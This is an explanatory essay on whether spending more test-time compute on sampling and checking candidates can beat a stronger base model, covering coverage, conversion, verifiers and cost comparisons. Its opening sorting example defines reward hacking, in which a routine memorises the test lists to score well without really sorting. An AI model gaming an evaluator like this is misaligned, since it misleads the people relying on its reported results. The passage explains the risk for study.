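# Can more evaluation of candidate solutions outperform a stronger base model?

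## What does it mean to scale evaluation instead of the model?

A language model can solve harder problems if its developers train a stronger version, or if its users let the existing version try many solutions, test each one, and use the results to try again. Scaling evaluation means deliberately doing more of this trial and testing, much as AI companies have enlarged their models. It applies to problems whose solutions can be tested, such as writing a program that someone can time or a proof that software can check. People disagree about how far it can substitute for a better model.

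### The basic terms, with a sorting routine as the example

Suppose a programmer wants a faster routine for sorting short lists of numbers and asks a language model, the *base model*, to write one. The model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay fixed throughout. Each routine it writes is a *candidate*. A test program, the *evaluator*, gives the candidate some unsorted lists, checks that it returns each one in order, and times the run. The number of test runs the programmer allows, say 200, is the *evaluation budget*. *Test-time compute* is all the computation used on the problem after training, including both writing and testing candidates.

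The programmer wants a routine that sorts every list correctly and runs fast in real software. That is the *true objective*, and the evaluator only approximates it. The tests may miss a list on which the routine fails, so that a wrong candidate passes (a *false positive*). Or the routine may store the answers to the test lists, which makes it very fast on those lists but unable to sort any others. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means raising the evaluator's score without serving the true objective.

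The example is close to a real one. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that builds sorting routines one processor instruction at a time. (DeepMind trained AlphaDev for this kind of search rather than using a language model with fixed weights, so it is relevant here for its evaluator.) Lists of three elements have so few orderings that the evaluator can test a routine on all of them. Speed was harder to judge. The team could count instructions for routines without branches, because shorter code is faster there. Code length was a less reliable guide to speed in routines that branch according to the length of the list, so the team timed those candidates across 100 machines.

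The measured gain also depends on the length of the sequence being sorted. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) reports improvements of up to 70% for short sequences and about 1.7% for sequences of more than 250,000 elements.

### Three ways to spend more around a fixed model

The programmer has 200 test runs to use. One option is *repeated sampling*, in which the model writes 200 routines independently and the programmer tests each once, then keeps the fastest that passes. More drafts make it more likely that at least one is good. Researchers call the share of problems with at least one correct candidate *coverage*. A good draft helps only if the selection step picks it, so *conversion* is the share of covered problems on which a correct candidate is the one submitted.

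Another plan is to have the model write only 20 routines and test each ten times, on more lists and more machines. The extra tests produce no new ideas, but they make the programmer more confident that the winner is correct and is the fastest. Timing is noisy enough for this to matter. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) identifies noise in runtime measurement as a major obstacle for benchmarks that count a program as faster when its measured time is lower than the reference program's. With 200 similar routines and one timing each, the winner may just be the one that ran when the machine was less busy.

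The number of checks can also grow much faster than the number of candidates. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats candidates and evaluator calls as separate budgets, because some selection rules compare every candidate with every other. Under such a rule, 20 candidates require 190 comparisons, and 200 require 19,900.

The programmer can also put the results of earlier tests into the next prompt, which turns the process into *guided search*. The prompt might include the last routine, the list it failed on, and how long it took on the others. The attempts have to run one after another, and a poor early direction can use up much of the budget, so a system may run several of these searches in parallel.

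*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) compares these options on nine tasks in which an AI agent builds a simple baseline solution. The mean score was 0.88 for a single attempt, 0.90 for the best of five, 0.92 for ten rounds, and 0.96 when the agent could iterate for up to five hours. The ordering is only suggestive, because none of the gains over a single attempt was statistically significant, and the single-attempt and best-of-five runs did not have the task documentation.

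### Larger models and longer reasoning

Training a larger model changes what the base model can do, and it uses compute once, before anyone poses a problem. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measures both training and sampling in arithmetic operations. Training a model with N parameters (weights) on D tokens (word fragments) takes about 6ND operations. Drawing k samples from it then takes about 2Nk operations per token. So 140 billion operations per token are enough for one sample from a 70-billion-parameter model or ten samples from a 7-billion-parameter model.

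The small model's drafts are worse, so it is not obvious whether ten of them beat one from a larger model. Roberts and colleagues optimised training and sampling together and found that the best plan was a much smaller model trained on far more data per parameter than the standard rule prescribes. However, they fitted this on models with under a billion parameters and counted a problem as solved if any sample was correct, which assumes a perfect evaluator that uses no compute.

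Letting a model reason longer in a single attempt keeps the base model fixed but doesn't use an evaluator. The model writes more about whether its routine is fast, but nobody times the routine. An early example is *s1* (2025), which used "budget forcing" to make a model keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%. Hariri and colleagues point out that a model following a single line of reasoning has no alternative to switch to, so if it starts from a misconception, it has to correct it along the way.

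The distinction is less clear for agents, which can run tests in the middle of one long session. Even for them, a longer session can improve results only slightly. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), an agent on a graph-classification task had a mean score of 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Running separate 6-hour agents and keeping the best result did better with the same total hours. A team of two agents working 6 hours each did better still, raising the mean by 5.4 points.

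### The case for scaling the loop

*Evaluation-driven Scaling for Scientific Discovery* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the central recent statement of this idea, uses "evaluation" to mean feedback on candidates from verifiers, simulators or scoring functions. Its argument concerns problems where "the model cannot honestly know the answer without trying something", a phrase from WILL's *SimpleTES*, the code repository that accompanies the paper. For example, whether a new sorting routine is faster than the old one depends on how a particular processor executes it. Someone could reason about that for a long time and still be wrong, whereas a two-second timing run measures it directly.

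Ye and colleagues argue that more thought per attempt is not enough on such problems, because progress depends on how many attempts get a real result back and how well those results shape later attempts. Most work on test-time scaling has used extra computation to generate more tokens, samples or turns. They want developers to scale the whole loop of proposing, evaluating and refining, and to deliberately divide the evaluation budget within it. They call this a "central axis" for discovery with language models.

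All of this depends on informative feedback. Lin, Lim and colleagues (2026) state this condition in *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery*, a study of the search for equations that fit observed data. They write that how a search divides its effort is central "given an informative verifier". If the timing run measures mostly noise, 10,000 timing runs will select a routine that scored well by luck.

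### The case for a better model

A stronger model's first draft of a routine already has some of the improvements the programmer is searching for. In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models the same prompt template, discarded the programs that failed a correctness check, and timed the rest. Twelve of the models solved more than 90% of 99 exercises from the programming site LeetCode. But the correct solutions from the slowest model took on average 1.6 times as long to run as those from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and on ten heavier computing tasks the gap was 3.6 times. No other model's solutions were significantly faster than GPT-6 Astra's.

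A stronger model also needs fewer trials because its drafts are better. Suppose one in 500 of the weak model's routines beats the existing routine, compared with one in 5 of the strong model's. On average, the weak model then needs 500 trials to find an improvement and the strong model needs 5. This difference hardly matters if each trial is a two-second timing run. But if each trial takes a day and they run one after another, the weak model's search takes well over a year on average.

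Some solutions may also be beyond the weak model's ability. If it never writes the necessary trick, the evaluator can keep rejecting bad routines forever. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on reasoning models, made a similar point in a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, when he said that a pigeon thinking hard about chess will not get far, even in a thousand years. Brown was talking about extra thinking, but the same reasoning applies to extra checking.

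Brown also predicts that scale will eliminate the need for much of the harness, the software developers now build around a model to direct its work. "The ideal harness is no harness," Brown said. Reasoning models have already replaced some of this software. Before they existed, engineers wrote elaborate systems that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning out of it. Reasoning models could reason when simply asked a question, and in many ways the old systems made their results worse.

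This is a strong objection to clever search software, but it seems weaker against the evaluator itself. Reasoning models displaced systems that supplied reasoning, which a better model can do without help, whereas a timing run supplies a measurement. Brown thinks it reasonable to give a chess-playing model a tool that checks whether a move is legal, but warns against relying on trial and error in the world, where a robot that has broken something cannot undo it. So much of the disagreement is about whether the developer's search software or the model should run the loop, and how many trials a good model would need.

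### Four things "outperform" can mean

Both sides can cite results in their favor, partly because they don't always make the same comparison. To illustrate, suppose a draft costs 1 cent from the weak model and 20 cents from the strong one, and a test run costs 1 cent. The weak model's 200 trials, each consisting of a draft and a test run, then cost $4.

The weak model can most easily beat a stronger model that answers only once. The strong model writes one routine for 20 cents. If the weak model's best routine is faster, trials have made up for the weaker model, but at 20 times the cost.

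At equal cost, the strong model also gets $4, which buys it 19 tested drafts. Buyers should care about this comparison, and it needs a stated unit. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured the cost of every call in dollars. The model GLM-5 cost less than a sixth as much per output token as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, yet one attempt at a mathematics problem cost 17.5 cents with GLM-5 and 10.3 cents with Opus, because GLM-5 used many more tokens. Counting attempts can also mislead. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that independent sampling gets five to seven times as many attempts from the same token budget as evolutionary search, a form of guided search that derives new candidates from the best earlier ones. Yang and colleagues also consider a stricter comparison, in which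 the cheap model's total cost may not exceed the cost of a single answer from the strong model. In the sorting example, that limit gives the weak model 10 trials.

If both models go into the same loop, each gets 200 trials, and the strong model's bill comes to $42. Evaluation is now equal on both sides, so a win for the weak model cannot come from more evaluation. It would mean that the weak model makes better use of feedback. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran 15 models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, through one identical evolutionary loop on eight tasks. Models that did well without the loop tended to finish well, but models with nearly equal starting ability could end far apart. The rate at which a model improved on the best result so far explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as starting ability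 did. (Some of that is built in, since a run that keeps improving will usually end high.)

The last comparison is with the best result known from any source, including human work. AlphaDev's routine for sorting three elements has 17 instructions, against 18 for the best human version. Such a record is valuable, but it is little help in comparing weak and strong models, because perhaps nobody has given a strong model the same search. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) reports new records on almost all the problems it attempted, using the open model gpt-oss-120b, where the previous best results had required closed frontier models. However, its method keeps training the model on the problem during the search, so the base model is not fixed. Song, Wang and Bu (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, describe such work as open-weight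 models outperforming systems that run frontier models without training them. The model and the method both differ in that comparison, so we cannot tell from the result alone which of them mattered.

Calling one model stronger than another assumes a test-time compute budget for each. Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that single-number benchmarks obscure what models can do, because scores increasingly depend on how much test-time compute the model used, and proposes curves of performance against compute instead. Ye and colleagues report that open models in their loop beat frontier-model baselines and that some of their solutions surpass the best-known results. The significance of the first result depends on how many trials the frontier models got, while the second holds regardless of how much compute was used.

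## How can many checked attempts by a weak model beat one attempt by a strong model?

A weak model that makes many attempts can beat a strong model that makes one, because only one of the weak model's attempts has to be correct, provided an evaluator can identify it. The number of attempts needed is easiest to calculate for a perfect evaluator, which accepts every correct candidate and rejects every wrong one.

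### The break-even calculation

Suppose the weak model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If every problem in a set has the same p, this is also the share of problems the model can expect to cover. Setting it equal to the strong model's chance on a single attempt gives the break-even number of attempts:

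k = ln(1 − p_strong) / ln(1 − p_weak)

If a weak model succeeds 20% of the time and a strong one succeeds 60% of the time, k = ln 0.4 / ln 0.8 ≈ 4.1. The weak model has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts and a 67% chance in five, so it needs five attempts to beat one attempt by the strong model.

It is then cheaper only if five attempts and five checks cost less than one strong attempt. At the prices in the sorting example (1 cent for a weak draft, 20 cents for a strong one, 1 cent for a test run), five tested drafts cost 10 cents, which is half the price of the strong model's answer. If a test run costs more than 3 cents, the advantage is gone. (A developer who runs the attempts one at a time can stop at the first correct one. That takes 3.4 attempts on average instead of five.)

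The number of attempts the weak model needs depends much more on its own success rate than on the strong model's. At a 20% success rate, it needs five attempts to match one attempt by a strong model that succeeds 60% of the time. If the strong model's rate rises to 99%, the weak model needs 21 attempts. If the weak model's rate falls to 1% instead, it needs 92.

The comparison so far gives the strong model only one attempt. If the strong model gets m tested attempts, the weak model needs 4.1 times m to match it. So on an equal budget, the weak model wins only if each of its tested attempts costs less than about a quarter as much as one of the strong model's.

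The independence assumption holds up well for repeated samples from one model. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed five separate sessions in which a small Llama model answered 500 mathematics problems 256 times each. The model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed from session to session. However, the assumption that every problem has the same p fails.

### Problems the weak model never solves

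Suppose the weak model's 20% success rate is an average across problems, and it solves half of them 40% of the time and the other half never. Five attempts then cover 46% of the problems instead of 67%, and no number of attempts can raise coverage above 50%, which is still below the strong model's 60%.

Bay and Yearick prove in general that putting the average success rate into the formula gives an upper bound on coverage, which the model reaches only if all problems are equally hard for it. As the number of attempts grows, coverage approaches the share of problems on which p is above zero. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, call the problems where p is zero blind spots. They point out that nobody can identify a blind spot from a finite number of failures, because the model might succeed once in a million attempts. When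 they doubled the attempts at a set of software tasks from eight to sixteen, coverage rose from 79.0% to 79.2%. That could mean the model had reached its limit, or that the remaining successes were very rare.

A strong model may be unable to solve some problems however many attempts it gets. Suppose it always solves 60% of problems and never solves the rest. A weak model with a 20% chance of solving each problem on each attempt overtakes it at five attempts. Training can produce a similar pattern. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning against an automatic checker, reports that success on one attempt and coverage at 256 attempts (the share of problems solved at least once) can move in opposite directions.

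A less extreme mixture of difficulties slows the growth of coverage without stopping it. On a benchmark with four equal parts, where the model's chance of success per attempt is 50%, 5%, 0.5% and 0.05%, the average chance is about 14%.

| Attempts per problem | Coverage if every problem has a 14% chance | Coverage with the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 78% | 36% |
| 100 | 100% | 61% |
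| 1,000 | 100% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99.8% |

With the mixture, each tenfold increase in attempts adds 22 to 25 points of coverage, over several orders of magnitude, until the hardest problems start to run out. Each gain of that size therefore takes ten times as many attempts as the one before.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Bradley Brown (not the Noam Brown of the previous section), Juravsky and colleagues found this kind of slow rise in real models in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They gave two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in four sets: two of mathematics word problems, one of formal proofs and one of competitive programming. In a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, a model has to fix real issues in software projects so that the project's tests pass. Each attempt there was a whole session with code-editing tools, so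 they gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct at most 250 attempts per issue.

Coverage rose smoothly on all five sets, often by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in attempts. All three models did worse than GPT-4o when each model got one attempt, but with more attempts their coverage exceeded GPT-4o's single-attempt result. On SWE-bench Lite, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43% with one attempt per issue.

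Lucky guesses may explain some of the gains for tiny models. Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters, went from solving 0.27% of the problems in one of the mathematics sets with one attempt to 57% with 10,000, but those problems have short final answers that a model could guess. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct answers that the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave to grade-school problems, and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, but that model was far better than Pythia-160M. On the competitive programming problems, where guessing is much harder, none of the eight Pythia models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts.

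The cost comparison used SWE-bench Lite, with the same agent software for every model:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total API cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.70% | $51 |

The weaker model beat the stronger one at less than a third of the cost, though this comparison doesn't cover current models and prices. The simple formula would have greatly overestimated the margin. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of solving any given issue, at least one of five attempts would have succeeded on 58% of the issues, about twice DeepSeek's actual share.

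DeepSeek benefited because the stronger models got only one attempt and because the tests that picked out its correct fixes were the same tests that defined success. A developer with a new bug often doesn't have a test that recognizes the right fix, so these figures are closer to coverage than to the success rate that developer would get.

Brown and colleagues also compared the two Llama models when both sampled repeatedly with the same total computation. The 8-billion-parameter model had higher coverage on grade-school mathematics and formal proofs at every budget. On competitive programming, the 70-billion-parameter model was almost always the better choice. So even with a good evaluator, whether the smaller model does better depends on the kind of problem.

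Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the shape of these curves. On any one problem, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially, by the same factor with each further attempt, which they confirmed on 128 of the mathematics problems. Yet the average failure rate across problems falls only as a power law, which is much slower. Both can be true if enough problems have tiny values of p. They prove that if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), the uncovered share eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−b), and that under mild conditions the reverse also holds. Halving the uncovered share then takes four times as many attempts when b is 0.5, and sixteen times as many when b is 0.25.

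A developer can therefore estimate b from the spread of success rates in a pilot run, without making thousands of attempts to measure the coverage curve. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to that curve.

### Coverage times conversion

Coverage turns into accuracy only when the selection step picks a correct candidate, which is what conversion measures:

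accuracy = coverage × conversion

With a perfect evaluator, conversion is 100%, so accuracy equals coverage. A proof checker is nearly perfect. Unit tests are less reliable because they can pass wrong solutions. Many questions have no test, so the system has to choose by majority vote or a model's judgement.

Brown and colleagues tested this case on the harder mathematics set, where the smaller Llama's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They tried majority voting, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) and a combination of the two. The method that gained most over that range raised accuracy from 40.50% to 41.41%. Its conversion fell from 49% to 42%, which cancelled nearly all of the extra coverage.

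The fall happens because the problems that a model first covers after thousands of attempts are those it almost always gets wrong, so the one correct candidate is among thousands of wrong ones. Majority voting can even get worse with more samples. Suppose a single attempt gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. In a thousand attempts, the model will almost certainly produce the right answer at least once, but the vote will almost certainly select the wrong one.

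Bay and Yearick prove that voting accuracy levels off at the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. With the small Llama model, coverage reached 88% at 256 samples, but voting accuracy reached 45% by about 64 samples and then barely changed. *ScaleDiag* (2026) found the same gap outside mathematics, when it tested models on finding the right place to click on a screen. Eight samples raised coverage by 5 to 11 points over a single answer, but the correct location often appeared only once or twice among the eight, and selection rules based on the positions of the guesses failed to pick it.

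Scoring each candidate separately can also stop improving results because too many candidates get the top score. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues used a model to score answers to grade-school mathematics problems, the rate of ties for the highest score rose from 56% to 93% as the pool grew from two candidates to eight.

Conversion can also be very high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, eight attempts by GPT-5.4 nano covered 79.0% of the tasks. A selection system that never saw the hidden tests submitted a correct fix on 76.4%, a conversion of 97%. This pool was fairly easy to choose from, though. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, so a random choice would have converted about 85%.

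In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) studied a harder case, in which agents complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. The 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B made 32 attempts at each task in one benchmark and solved 85.0% of the tasks at least once. When it judged its own attempts, it picked a correct one on 54.2% of all tasks, which is a conversion of 64% of the tasks it had solved. When the much larger GLM-5.2 judged the same attempts, it picked a correct one on 64.6% of all tasks, a conversion of 76%. So a stronger model can be useful as a judge even when it writes none of the candidates, and a weak model that has to judge its own work is at a disadvantage in both writing and judging.

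### Training a larger model or sampling from a small one

Brown and colleagues worked with existing models, while Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked whether a developer should train a larger model in the first place. They tested a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition mathematics problems. The system selected its answers without access to the correct ones, so the results measure accuracy, not coverage.

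"Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters" tested two ways of using extra compute. In one, a trained verifier scored each step of a solution and guided a search. In the other, a model fine-tuned to revise its own answers did so repeatedly. Neither method was best for every problem, so the researchers sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty, based on the model's success rate over 2,048 samples, and chose the best strategy for each level. This matched the accuracy of plain best-of-N sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute.

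The small model was compared with one about 14 times larger, which answered each question once. "Matched compute" in this comparison includes training. Say the small model takes X operations to train and Y to answer every question it will ever get once. The larger model takes 14 times as many for each, or 14(X + Y) in total. With the same total, the small model has 13X + 14Y operations left for answers after training.

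So the small model's compute allowance depends on how heavily people use it. Snell and colleagues measure usage by R, the ratio of tokens generated in use to tokens used in training. By their formula, the small model gets about 258 times its normal compute per question when R is 0.08, 63 times when R is 0.4, and 16 times when R is 11. For someone choosing between two existing models, the training compute has already been spent, so the fair multiple is 14.

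With these allowances, the small model generally won on easy and medium problems, and did best when usage was low. The larger model usually won on hard problems or under heavy use. No search method made meaningful progress on the hardest fifth of the problems, which is what we would expect from the coverage formula when p is close to zero. The comparison somewhat favored the small model because it left out the compute needed to estimate each problem's difficulty.

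### What later experiments confirmed and qualified

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, reproduced the main result with open models. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, guided by a model that scored each step, beat a single answer from the 405-billion-parameter version. It scored 75.6% against 71.4% on a standard mathematics set, and 30.0% against 23.3% (nine problems against seven) on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition with only 30 problems. With 512 samples, the 1-billion-parameter version also narrowly beat the largest model on the standard set, but it scored only 10.0% on the AIME.

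The gains in Liu and colleagues' experiments also shrank as the base model improved. On the standard set, the 1-billion-parameter Llama rose from 26.0% to 66.2%, while a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 83.8% to 91.8%. Some of the step-scoring models had 72 billion parameters, so a small model in these experiments may have been paired with a large evaluator.

More seriously, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Kinetics* that counting only arithmetic makes small models look more efficient than they are. To write each new token, a chip also has to fetch stored data about all the earlier ones, and the amount of this data shrinks far less than the model does. For a 32,000-token text, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters needs 3.5 gigabytes of it, while one with 32 billion needs only 8.

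When Sadhukhan and colleagues counted memory traffic, a 14-billion-parameter model with fewer attempts was more efficient on the AIME than smaller models with more attempts. Below 14 billion parameters, extra compute was better used on a larger model, while from that size up it was better used on more attempts, until returns diminished. The threshold was 7 billion in another model family, so the exact number is only a rough guide. Counting memory traffic affects the comparisons based on arithmetic in both founding studies, but probably not the SWE-bench prices, since providers presumably charge for that traffic too.

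Suvarna and colleagues' results show that the simple break-even formula can greatly underestimate the number of attempts needed with recent models. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, the 9-billion-parameter model Tmax-9B solved 31.5% of tasks in one attempt and GLM-5.2 solved 62.3%. The formula gives a break-even number of 2.6, so three attempts should have been enough for Tmax-9B to match GLM-5.2. But Tmax-9B reached only 61.8% with 32 attempts, even when the benchmark's own tests were used to select among them. GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion parameters per token, so if the attempts are of similar length, 32 attempts by Tmax-9B take about seven times as much arithmetic as one by GLM-5.2.

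On an easier set of terminal tasks, the small model scored 84.0% after 32 attempts, beating GLM-5.2's 72.8% after one attempt. But GLM-5.2 reached 92.0% when it also had 32 attempts.

The stronger model's advantage is clearest on very hard problems. The research group Epoch AI ran GPT-5, a 2025 model, 32 times on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that coverage grew more slowly with each doubling of the number of runs and seemed to level off below 50%. Pooling every run of every model Epoch AI had tested brought coverage to 57%. On the benchmark's hardest tier, all the models Epoch AI had run had together solved 13 of 48 problems. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the stronger GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 15 in a single run, including four that no model had solved before.

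## Does it pay to check each candidate more thoroughly?

Spending more on judging the same candidates can raise conversion. Whether this is worth the money depends on what kind of mistakes the evaluator makes and on what else the money could buy, usually more candidates.

### Trained verifiers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model to judge candidate solutions. They first trained a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters to solve grade-school mathematics problems. They then used it to generate 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer. They used these labels to train a second model of the same size, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. On a new problem, the system generated 100 candidates and submitted the one the verifier rated highest.

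This system slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model trained on the same problems and answering each question once. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain to that from making the model about 30 times larger. However, writing and scoring 100 candidates with two 6-billion-parameter models takes about seven times as much arithmetic as writing one answer of the same length with the large model.

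Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to 400 per problem and then began to fall, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. Using a large model to write solutions and a small one to judge them worked much better than the reverse.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Cobbe and colleagues' verifier outputs a number directly. A language model can instead write an analysis of the candidate before giving its verdict, and it can do this many times, with a different analysis each time.

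In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 responses to each question and checked each one up to 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the response as a formal proof, looked for errors, and judged the answer correct or incorrect. A response's score was the share of checks in which the model judged it correct. If the best responses had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

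The stronger model in the comparison was o1-Preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which answered each question once. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Gemini, one response | Gemini, majority vote of 200 | Gemini, 200 checked responses | o1-Preview, one response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 428 |
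| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 131 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 95 |

Gemini's lead over o1-Preview is clear only on MATH. On the other three benchmarks, the lead is only one to four questions, from a single run. The comparison also uses published scores for o1-Preview. When Zhao and colleagues ran o1-Preview themselves, it scored lower on the AIME (26% instead of 44%) but higher on LiveBench Reasoning (77% instead of 67%), where it would have beaten Gemini's 69%.

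The comparison with majority voting is a better test of checking, because both methods chose from 200 responses. Checking produced between 4 and 22 more correct answers per benchmark than voting did. Voting over 1,000 responses instead of 200 added almost nothing. On one AIME question, 124 of the 200 responses gave the same wrong answer and only one was right. The correct response passed 98% of its checks, while the common wrong answer passed 36%.

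At the time, 10,000 checks cost about $650 per AIME question. A single answer from o1-Preview presumably cost a tiny fraction of that. The cost falls to about $200 if the system drops weak responses after ten checks, and to $12 if the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash also does the checking. But Flash was worse at checking. When it checked Gemini Pro's responses, the MATH score was 456, slightly below the 460 from a plain vote.

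### Charging for the checks

A fair comparison gives the voting method the same total budget, including what the other method spends on checks. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, did this with models that both wrote and checked solutions. If a system writes S solutions and checks each one V times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the cost in units of one solution is

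cost = S × (1 + λV)

The fine-tuned checkers could write twice as much text as a solution contains, so λ was 2. Generating one solution and checking it 32 times therefore took as much compute as generating 65 unchecked solutions for a vote.

When Singhi and colleagues ignored this cost, checking looked efficient, because it matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. The picture changed when they included it:

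| Model and benchmark | Compute needed to match voting | Largest gain over voting | Compute needed for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8 points | 128 times |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4 points | 512 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7 points | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5 points | 16 times |

These gains are also small in absolute terms. The MATH tests used 128 problems, so 3.8 points is about five problems.

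Checking did better on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, it nearly doubled the small Llama model's score, but it used 256 times as much compute as voting. A checker fine-tuned for the job needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute to reach the same accuracy as one without fine-tuning.

These results are compatible with Zhao and colleagues' large gains. In Singhi and colleagues' main experiment, voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions. Up to that point, generating another solution is usually a better use of compute than running another check. Beyond it, more votes don't help, but checking can still find a correct answer that the majority missed. Zhao and colleagues started with 200 responses, where voting had already levelled off.

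Even when more checking helps, a developer with more compute should increase the number of solutions faster than the number of checks per solution. In Singhi and colleagues' fits, the best number of solutions grew as the 0.57 power of compute, and the best number of checks per solution as the 0.39 power. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

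Another option is to make the checks very cheap. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, returned to verifiers that output a score without writing any analysis. Theirs had 1.5 billion parameters and judged solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model. With 32 solutions to each problem from the 2025 AIME, the results were:

| How the system chose the answer | Accuracy |
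|---|---|
| A single solution, no choice | 51.9% |
| Highest verifier score | 60.8% |
| Majority vote | 66.6% |
| Vote weighted by verifier score | 68.8% |

The verifier alone did worse than a plain vote, since a single wrong solution with a high score can decide the result. The weighted vote adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer, so a wrong answer wins only if many solutions reach it or several of them score highly. The weighted vote gained 2.2 points over the plain vote and added only 2% to the arithmetic. Scoring 32 solutions took 1.7 seconds, compared with 24 minutes to write them.

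Montgomery and colleagues also tested a verifier that writes out its reasoning. Checking each solution once with it took over 50% more computation than writing the solutions. They also compared checking each solution twice this way with a method that combines agreement among solutions with scores that need little computation. The combined method did better at every time limit below 22.5 minutes per problem, in one case by 15.3 points, but the reasoning verifier did better with more time.

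For questions with short answers, a score that takes little compute is almost always worth adding, while long written checks are worth the compute only after the gains from voting have levelled off. Voting requires answers that can match, and two correct programs are rarely identical, so a system that writes programs has to rely more on its judge.

### Comparing candidates and repeating judgments

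Judges of long agent runs often give several candidates the same score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports ties in 27% of comparisons on a benchmark of terminal tasks. Its method breaks ties by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge model assigns to each. If the model gives 14 a probability of 60% and 15 a probability of 40%, the candidate gets 14.4.

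With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, this raised the share of pairs in which a successful run scored above a failed one from 73.1% to 77.5%. Kwok and colleagues also tried repeating the judgment 16 times, which raised the share from 74.7% to 77.4%, a small gain for 16 times as much judging. Asking about three separate criteria needed fewer calls and did slightly better, reaching 78.3%, compared with at most 76.4% for any one criterion.

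Finer scores don't always separate the candidates clearly. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applied this method to 36 tasks that had both successful and failed runs, and the score gap was below 0.02 on 14 of them.

Showing the judge two candidates side by side can help, because errors are likely where the two disagree. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the final round of paired comparisons raised the MATH score from 457 to 467. Without that round, checking the candidates would have done slightly worse than a vote.

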